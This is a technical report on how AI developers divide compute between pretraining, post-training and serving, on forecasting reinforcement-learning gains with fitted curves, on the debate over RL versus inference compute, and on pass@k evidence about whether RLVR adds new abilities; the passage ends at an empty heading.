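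Thinking Machines' estimates vary widely depending on which compute is counted, even without the teacher's own training. On-policy distillation used a ninth of the FLOP of SFT if the SFT data already existed, but a thirtieth if someone still had to generate it. What to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. A developer planning a run needs to know how much additional compute it will use, so an existing dataset adds nothing to the total. An outsider who wants to know how much compute produced a model's abilities has to include the teachers, but should avoid counting a shared teacher again for every student.

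Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from third-party models, so the company's compute records should cover nearly all of the training that went into it.

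## What developers have spent on post-training, 2022 to 2026

Few developers publish compute records, so outsiders rely on a handful of company statements and a larger number of estimates. Published figures for post-training's share of compute can seem to contradict each other because they are shares of different totals.

### Three totals

The smallest total is the compute for the final training run, which covers the pretraining and post-training of a model the company releases. Research compute is larger because it also includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The largest total is all the compute a company uses, including compute for serving users.

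Suppose a company buys $10 billion of compute in a year and uses half to serve users and half for research. It spends $500 million of the research half on final runs, including $250 million for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then accounts for 50% of the final runs, 5% of research compute and 2.5% of the company's total. If half of the remaining $4.5 billion goes to reinforcement learning experiments, counting them raises its share of the total to 25%, although the released models are the same.

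These proportions are close to OpenAI's. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to final runs for released models. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

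MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research compute ($141 million and $216 million over a year) when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those amounts with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later. They converted FLOP into dollars as follows:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{3600\,F\,u}\times p$$

Here *C* is the model's training FLOP, *F* is a chip's top speed in FLOP per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and *p* is the hourly price of a chip. The article's assumed range for *u* is 15–35% for pretraining and SFT. For reinforcement learning, the article gives 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix.

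Reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share of dollars than of FLOP, as it does for chip-hours. If utilization (*u*) is 25% for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning, a reinforcement learning stage that uses 10% as many FLOP as pretraining costs 25% as much.

The figure for MiniMax is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated training compute went into one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the research total still includes work on them. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to have higher shares. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is correct.

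### Final runs

In 2022, OpenAI's post-training of InstructGPT used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, and the ratio changed little over the next two years. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The table gives later figures for individual models.

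| Model | Compared with pretraining | Stages counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 20% | Reinforcement learning | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | Under 1% | Reinforcement learning | Estimate from NVIDIA's chip-hours, Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | Under 0.01% | Reinforcement learning | Estimate from Microsoft's report, Epoch AI |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About equal | Reinforcement learning | Chart by xAI |
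| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Over 10% | All post-training | Statement by DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | Over 100% | Reinforcement learning | Statement by Cursor |

OpenAI's reasoning models are missing because the company said only that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI was almost certainly counting reinforcement learning alone. On OpenAI's chart, the earliest version of o1 used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. If that were its total training compute, it would have been unlikely to solve any competition maths problems.

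The 20% for DeepSeek-R1 is probably too high. It comes from Ege Erdil's estimate that the reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports 5.3 million rollouts for R1-Zero. Even if every rollout had reached the length limit, they would have totaled 211 billion tokens, or about 2% of pretraining compute. R1's own rounds of reinforcement learning would have had to generate another 1.8 trillion tokens for the two models' total to reach Erdil's estimate.

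The figures for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning are low for a different reason. NVIDIA first fine-tuned its model on data generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used data from o3-mini, so much of the reinforcement learning behind the models' abilities took place at other companies. Both models still scored well on benchmarks, which makes benchmark scores a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning a developer paid for itself.

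In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning (quoted by Epoch AI). He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions. That June, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, still described the labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with their spending on pretraining.

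A month later, xAI's chart showed Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute about level with its pretraining compute. The chart is weak evidence because it gave no FLOP figures, but the amounts are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so an even split would mean xAI spent about $250 million on reinforcement learning.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, released that August. Epoch AI thinks it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. The reasoning methods of late 2024 had let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer who once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Post-training's share of the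 total rises from 1% to 9%, although spending on it stays the same.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a base model as large as GPT-4.5's, but according to Epoch AI, competition left it too little time to run the experiments and collect enough suitable tasks. The final training run got smaller with GPT-5, while OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

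DeepSeek's figure for V3.2, "over 10%", is a share of pretraining cost. If DeepSeek measured that cost in chip-hours, post-training could have used as little as 4% of the pretraining FLOP, assuming the same utilisation rates as before.

Composer 1.5 has the highest ratio in the table. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports Cursor's statement that, after a twentyfold increase on the same base model, reinforcement learning took more compute than pretraining that model. This ratio depends as much on the size of the base model as on the length of the run, so a company that adapts a modest base model to one kind of work can pass 100% fairly easily. Digital Applied, a consultancy, also claims that post-training now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier labs generally, but one of its examples, DeepSeek-R1, falls far short of that even on Erdil's estimate.

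### All the compute of two companies

The claim that post-training now dominates rests mainly on an estimate by an outside firm, SemiAnalysis, for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, which Lambert reproduces from the news site OfficeChai. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of the two companies' compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning together rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters, including the 7% and the 55%, are projections.

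The remaining share, which should be mostly serving users, is 28% at the start and 38% at the end. Epoch AI's figures for serving are somewhat higher. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving, with more going to research in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports of $4.1 billion for training models in 2025 and a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. That margin implies $2.7 billion for serving, or 40% of training and serving combined.

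Weighting each company's share by the chips it was using at the end of 2025 puts serving at about 46% of the combined compute. The two sources cover different periods, which may explain why SemiAnalysis's figure differs, or they may classify the work differently. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, also used a figure of 40% for serving in remarks quoted by the newsletter The AI Corner.

Serving may stay near half of a company's compute because both training and serving can improve a model's answers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can train the model more or let it compute more for each answer. A company that put nearly all its chips into one of these would usually gain by moving some to the other. If serving keeps its share, post-training can grow faster than the company's total compute only by taking chips from other research.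 In SemiAnalysis's series, those chips came from pretraining.

Pretraining compute may have grown even as its share fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If Anthropic grew at the same pace and both companies kept it up through 2026, their combined compute would grow about 45-fold over the period of SemiAnalysis's series. Pretraining compute would then have grown nearly fivefold while its share fell from 67% to 7%, and post-training compute would have grown about 500-fold.

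SemiAnalysis's categories must also cover much more than final runs. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so they can't account for most of the 67% of its total compute attributed to pretraining. Most of that 67% presumably went to experiments and unreleased models, and much of the 55% for post-training probably goes to them too.

Several models can also share one pretraining run. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, so it could pretrain once and run reinforcement learning many times. The ratio of post-training to pretraining across the two companies is projected to be about eight to one by the end of 2026, but there may be no released model with a ratio close to that.

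### OpenAI's base models

In November 2026, OpenAI released evidence that doesn't depend on spending estimates. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a score for each of the company's main base models since GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal code that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki wants developers to use such scores to agree on shared limits.

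The score is log-perplexity, the cross-entropy loss averaged over the tokens of that text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the token that came next.

The scores come from base models, so they help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's products improved greatly over those years, so most of the improvement must have come from post-training, including the training of reasoning models. SemiAnalysis had already credited 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and more reinforcement learning compute, because the models shared the GPT-4o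 base.

The scores improve quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. This is compatible with a small pretraining share, because 7% of a much larger total can still be enough to train better base models.

The scores don't show how much compute each model took. Better methods can reach the same loss with less compute, so compute could have either stayed constant or fallen while the scores were flat. Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, so the scores can't show how large the reinforcement learning runs were.

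A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may have flattened the middle of the series. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more text, and a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 scores 0.96 instead of 0.91. Some of the apparent standstill could then be real progress. The researcher Toby Ord has worried that the graph's whole shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

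Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each has its own tokenizer and data. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use the test set. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer.

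Even within OpenAI's series, equal reductions in the score may not be equally important. No model can score zero, because some of the code is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum. If he is right, a slower decline in the score would be poor evidence that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

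### The forecast of May 2025

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning would soon slow. OpenAI had increased this compute tenfold in four months, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Once reinforcement learning made up most of a run, its compute could grow only as fast as the run's total. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach that limit within about a year and thought that progress in reasoning models might then slow as well.

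The date depends on where reinforcement learning started. Suppose it began at Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the largest runs were at 10²⁶. After *t* months the two are equal when

$$6\times10^{23}\cdot 10^{t/4} = 10^{26}\cdot 4^{t/12}$$

which gives about 11 months. If the true starting point was ten times lower, as DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero suggest, the answer is 16 months. An error of a factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by only five months, because growth at that pace makes up the difference quickly.

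Developers reached that point at very different times, if they reached it at all. According to xAI's chart, Grok 4 got there within two months of the forecast, while DeepSeek reported a little over 10% at the end of the year. The forecast holds up well on growth in compute. SemiAnalysis's series implies a 500-fold increase over 33 months, or about tenfold a year, which is much slower than the jump from o1 to o3, though the average may hide a faster stretch in the middle. Once post-training has 55% of all compute, its share can't double, so it has to grow roughly in line with the total.

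The suggestion that progress might slow has less support. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems once it upgraded to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. This is one company's account of its own models, but it suggests that better pretraining supplied some of the gains as reinforcement learning compute could no longer grow as fast. In September 2025, Epoch AI had similarly predicted that total training compute would start rising again and that GPT-6 would probably use more of it than GPT-4.5.

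### No breakdown by method

Almost no source gives separate compute figures for SFT, RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR. The InstructGPT paper gives separate figures for SFT and PPO, but it describes a single model from 2022. SemiAnalysis puts all four methods into one category, and DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 covers post-training as a whole. Epoch AI's figures for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning cover only reinforcement learning, not the SFT that came before it.

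Long RLVR runs probably account for most of the growth, since RLVR took far more compute than SFT, RLHF or an AI judge in the example of a model with 30 billion active parameters. But in that example, a program graded every rollout. Language models grade many tasks that have no answer key, so some of what companies count as reinforcement learning is RLAIF. To separate RLVR from RLAIF, an outsider would need to know how many rollouts each kind of task received, how long they were and what graded them.

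## Predicting what more reinforcement learning will buy

Before doubling an RLVR run, a developer needs to estimate the gain. In pretraining, developers fit a curve to the results of small runs and extend it to predict those of larger ones. The first large-scale study of this approach for reinforcement learning in language models came out in 2025. Such forecasts have held up when extended slightly beyond the fitted data, but different formulas give widely different predictions when extended much further.

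### Fitting a curve to a run

The developer sets aside some problems that the policy never trains on and measures the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on them at regular intervals during the run. The developer then chooses a formula that relates pass rate to compute and fits its constants to the measurements so far. With the fitted formula, the developer can forecast the pass rate for any larger amount of compute and check the forecast by continuing the run.

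Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test this procedure. They held out 1,000 maths problems and had the policy attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. To the results they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*C* is the compute used so far, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Going from half of the possible gain to 90% of it takes nine times the compute if *B* is 1, and three times if *B* is 2.

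The researchers left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate climbed quickly in almost a straight line during that period. They paired ceilings from 45% to 80% with many midpoints, found the best *B* for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

In their longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours was still accurate at 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

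The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, in which the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to a power of compute. Fitted to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, a power law gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered that to 74%, while the sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. The two formulas behave alike late in a run, and Khatri and colleagues got the right ceiling from the power law when they fitted it only to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours. However, a developer has to complete much of the run to collect that data.

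### Ceiling and speed

A developer who estimates *A* and *B* separately can check whether a change makes the final model better or only helps it reach the same performance sooner.

| Change | Main effect in Khatri and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Longer responses, or more rollouts per update | Higher ceiling but slower early progress |
| CISPO loss, or 32-bit numbers in the last layer | Higher ceiling in the early recipe, little change in the final one |
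| Different ways of averaging the loss or normalising advantages | Mainly speed |
| Sending new parameters to the generators during rollouts | Mainly speed |

Model size had a large effect. Scout did better than the 8-billion-parameter model ever did, with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

To test their final recipe, Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions had similar ceilings but differed in how quickly they approached them. Going back to DAPO's clipped loss, for example, lowered the exponent *B* from 2.01 to 1.77, so a run needs 3.5 times the midpoint compute, instead of 3.0 times, to make 90% of its possible gain. A developer therefore can't expect the gains from changes that raised the ceiling in one project to add up in another.

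A fitted curve also applies only while training stays stable. The study's baseline recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which the formula could not have predicted.

A good forecast on held-out problems also doesn't guarantee progress on other tests. Khatri and colleagues took their held-out problems from the same dataset as their training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on other tests had stopped improving.

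### Why a short run can't reveal the ceiling

Suppose a run starts at a pass rate of 30% and has a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a *B* of 1. The sigmoid gives 50% at 10,000 GPU-hours, 66% at 100,000 and almost 70% at a million. A developer who has trained for 20,000 GPU-hours has to estimate these constants from the measurements so far.

A log-linear curve, which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, fits those measurements almost as well. So does a sigmoid with a ceiling of 90%, a midpoint of about 27,000 hours and a *B* of 0.74. The table compares all three curves, which agree at 5,000 and 20,000 hours.

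| GPU-hours | Sigmoid, 70% ceiling | Sigmoid, 90% ceiling | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 40,000 | 62% | 64% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 66% | 74% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 86% | 94% |

At 40,000 hours, twice the compute used for the fit, the forecasts differ by about two points, which is close to the noise between repeated runs. At a million hours they differ by 24 points. The log-linear forecast passes 100% at about 1.8 million hours, so it must fail before that.

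Several groups used the log-linear law in 2026 despite this flaw. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, write it as

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *R*_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, *C*_ref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds *B* points. This *B* is different from the exponent in the sigmoid. Shen and colleagues derive the law as an approximation to the middle of the sigmoid. They trained small language models on chess puzzles, and most of their runs ended well before the scores levelled off. They argue that such runs contain too little information to estimate a ceiling, so it is better to leave the ceiling out. They also relate *B* to how much pretraining the model has had.

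Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws on the same runs. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, which took nearly twice the GPU-hours.

Both laws fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the mixed run began to level off and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. A fairly small change to the training data therefore changed which law predicted better. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests and for averages over many tests, but much less reliable for individual coding and planning tests, where scores moved erratically.

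Cheng and colleagues also explain why both laws fit so well. They model a response as two choices, first a strategy for the problem and then the steps that carry it out. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of strategies that work. In a simplified case with one training problem, they prove that either formula closely approximates this change over a limited range. A developer should therefore expect both laws to fit almost perfectly, and that fit is weak evidence of which one will hold later.

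The forecasts in these two studies reached at most 2.8 times the fitted compute. For agents that play games, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable forecasts up to 100 times beyond the fitted range, using a log-linear law. Part of the difference may come from the measure, an Elo rating, which scores relative strength and has no maximum, whereas a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

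A developer planning a language-model run can fit both laws and treat the gap between their predictions as the minimum uncertainty. Committing to one doubling of compute at a time and refitting after each is safer than paying for a tenfold increase based on one early curve.

### Ord's argument that returns are poor

A developer can also raise scores without more training by letting the finished model reason for longer. This takes more inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares the two options and concludes that training is much less effective.

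Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024, which plot scores on AIME, a competition maths test, against the logarithm of compute. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord therefore estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

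The figure is approximate. A rise of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points each, so a 60-point gain would take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. A later chart combining o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the same gain. The ratio of the slopes determines an exponent, so a small error in reading either chart changes the result a lot.

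Ord also checked the rule against differences between models. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. OpenAI used ten times more compute to train o3 than o1, for which the rule predicts a factor of √10, or 3.2. o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on two other tests. This fits the rule only if OpenAI increased reinforcement learning tenfold again for GPT-5, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

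Ord thinks reinforcement learning has improved models mainly by making longer reasoning useful. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model it was probably built from. The reasoning model was only slightly better at the same response length, but it could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, which brought most of the improvement. Those extra tokens add to the cost of every answer, unlike training, which the developer pays for once.

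Poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little while it was a tiny part of training. If a developer raises it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute grows by only 9%. By Ord's rule, getting the same gain from inference would triple the compute used for every response. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 before further gains required much more compute.

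He also estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers estimated that about 1,000 times more inference compute would have the same effect. Doubling the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which no developer could afford. The result depends on two uncertain conversions, so it is much less reliable than the comparison on AIME.

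### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, more inference often takes less compute than more training, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs.

The slopes behind Ord's rule rest on a few points from early models, and OpenAI removed the compute figures from its original o1 charts. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI notes that the pass rate rose more than twice as steeply under Khatri and colleagues' recipe as under GRPO, although at far lower compute than OpenAI used. Under Ord's rule, doubling the slope would reduce the required increase in training compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, so a tenfold increase in training compute would give the same return as a tenfold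 increase in inference compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its methods improved that much.

The second objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that benchmark scores may overstate the ability of the small distilled models behind some of the savings.

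Because costs fall over time, a task should not stay expensive once a model can do it. But each new level of ability still has a high initial cost, which was Ord's main concern for companies at the frontier.

Other critics said that comparing slopes misses the purpose of training. Gains from longer reasoning also level off, and training can raise the level they reach. If an older model can't solve a task however long it works, a conversion rate between training and inference is meaningless for that task.

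Critics also questioned Ord's explanation for the poor returns. He linked them to reinforcement learning supplying less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. The critics objected that a constant disadvantage would only move the curve to the right, and that the disadvantage would have to grow during training to make the curve less steep.

Longer rollouts could have that effect. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates. Using 100 times as much compute then gives only ten times as many updates, which halves the slope if gains follow the logarithm of the number of updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training. If this explanation is right, part of the weak slope comes from teaching the policy to reason for longer, and a run with a fixed response length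 might have a steeper slope.

Rejection sampling or distillation can also train a model to keep gains that first came from extra inference compute. A model trained on the correct answers from long reasoning may need fewer tokens to solve the same problems, so the extra compute may not be needed every time the model is used.

### What later results show

The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured how newer models use extra inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 models on software, maths, medicine and expert knowledge. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. The study also included existing data from two sets of cybersecurity tasks.

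Scores often kept rising far beyond the usual token limits. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the limit was raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, though, every model's scores levelled off within the usual limit. Extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running code.

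Some of the gain came from the rules of the test. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version the researchers told them whether each answer was correct. People using a model on a new problem usually can't give it that feedback.

These results support Ord's claim that harder tasks need much more inference. According to The Decoder, agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a human expert a minute, and millions on tasks that take an hour. On those round figures, a task 60 times longer needs about 1,000 times more tokens. If that pattern continues, inference costs will rise faster than task length.

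The results also support his critics. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large token limits, solving harder tasks more reliably. Older models whose scores had already levelled off would not have caught up with extra tokens. But the newer models differ from the older ones in pretraining and data as well as reinforcement learning, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from any one of them.

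Ord's broader conclusion, that pretraining had stalled and inference was the only form of compute scaling left, has held up less well. OpenAI's base models have since improved quickly, and the company credits them with part of its recent progress in mathematics. Ord's 10,000-fold rule remains untested on newer models, because no leading developer has published a chart like the ones for o1 and o3 with compute figures.

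### Reasoning for longer than in training

Both sides of the dispute left open whether a model can benefit from more reasoning than it used in training. James Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this ability "compute extrapolation". Suppose a developer trains a model with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. When people then use the model with a limit of a million tokens, its scores keep rising past 100,000 if it has this ability and level off there if it doesn't.

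Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 lacked this ability, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some subjects. He expects it to work best in areas such as maths and cybersecurity, where a model can easily check its own progress.

He defines the starting point, *N*, so that tasks using no more than *N* FLOP each account for 99% of training compute. This stops one unusually long training task from changing the result. If *f* is a curve fitted to scores up to *N*, the score at a larger amount of compute *C* is

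$$f(N) + p\,[\,f(C) - f(N)\,]$$

The value of *p* is the fraction of the gain expected from the earlier trend that the model actually achieves. If the curve is at 60% at *N* and would reach 70% at ten times *N* if the trend continued, a model that scores 65% there has a *p* of 0.5. A *p* of 0 means that extra compute no longer helps. Tillman also proposes recording the multiple of *N* at which improvement stops.

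Compute extrapolation, in which training on short rollouts also improves longer reasoning, would raise the returns to reinforcement learning. Rollouts five times longer take roughly five times the compute, so a developer could save a lot of compute by training on short ones. A forecast based on scores at the training length would then understate the value of the run. The gains would still require more compute for every answer, as Ord argued.

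Outsiders can't yet measure the effect, because developers don't publish how much compute they use on each training task. McFadyen and colleagues' models improved with millions of tokens, but this isn't clear evidence of compute extrapolation, because those totals include text the models read as well as text they wrote, and some of the models may have trained on very long tasks. A developer has the training records needed to find *N* and can test the model at 2, 10 and 100 times *N* before deciding whether to use longer rollouts.

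## Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can pretrain a better base model or run RLVR for longer. The best split depends partly on whether RLVR can give a model new abilities. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what the finished model can do, and solving harder problems takes more pretraining. If it can create abilities, a long enough run may produce a model that solves problems the base model never could.

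### Measuring reach with pass@k

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model's pass@k on a test is its average pass@k over the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large *k* shows how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally. One can rise while the other falls, as in this made-up test with two problems.

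| Model | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Someone who asks each question once is much better off with the trained model, even though it can no longer solve problem 2.

In practice, researchers don't know *p*. They generate *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes a correct one:

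$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct attempt in ten, this gives a pass@5 of 50%. Putting the observed 10% into the first formula instead gives 41%, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

A high pass@k is useful only if the correct attempt can be identified. A programmer can use a good test suite to find a working function among a hundred candidates, but a client with a hundred legal opinions has no such test for them.

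### The case that RLVR only elicits

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. For maths they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on two sets of school and competition problems. The trained models did better on all six maths tests with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Tests in programming and in maths with images showed the same pattern.

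A base model given enough attempts will guess some answers, so the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

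In one of the researchers' own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, and so did sampling more randomly to match the base model's entropy, but the base model still scored higher at large *k*. The choice of algorithm mattered little, since the trained model's pass@1 on held-out problems stayed 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256 across all six algorithms tested.

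Distillation behaved differently. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses scored well above its base model throughout the range of *k*.

Some of this evidence is thin. To show that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, Yue and colleagues measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's responses, but only for two problems. They also leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually outperform the base model.

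### Problems the base model never solved

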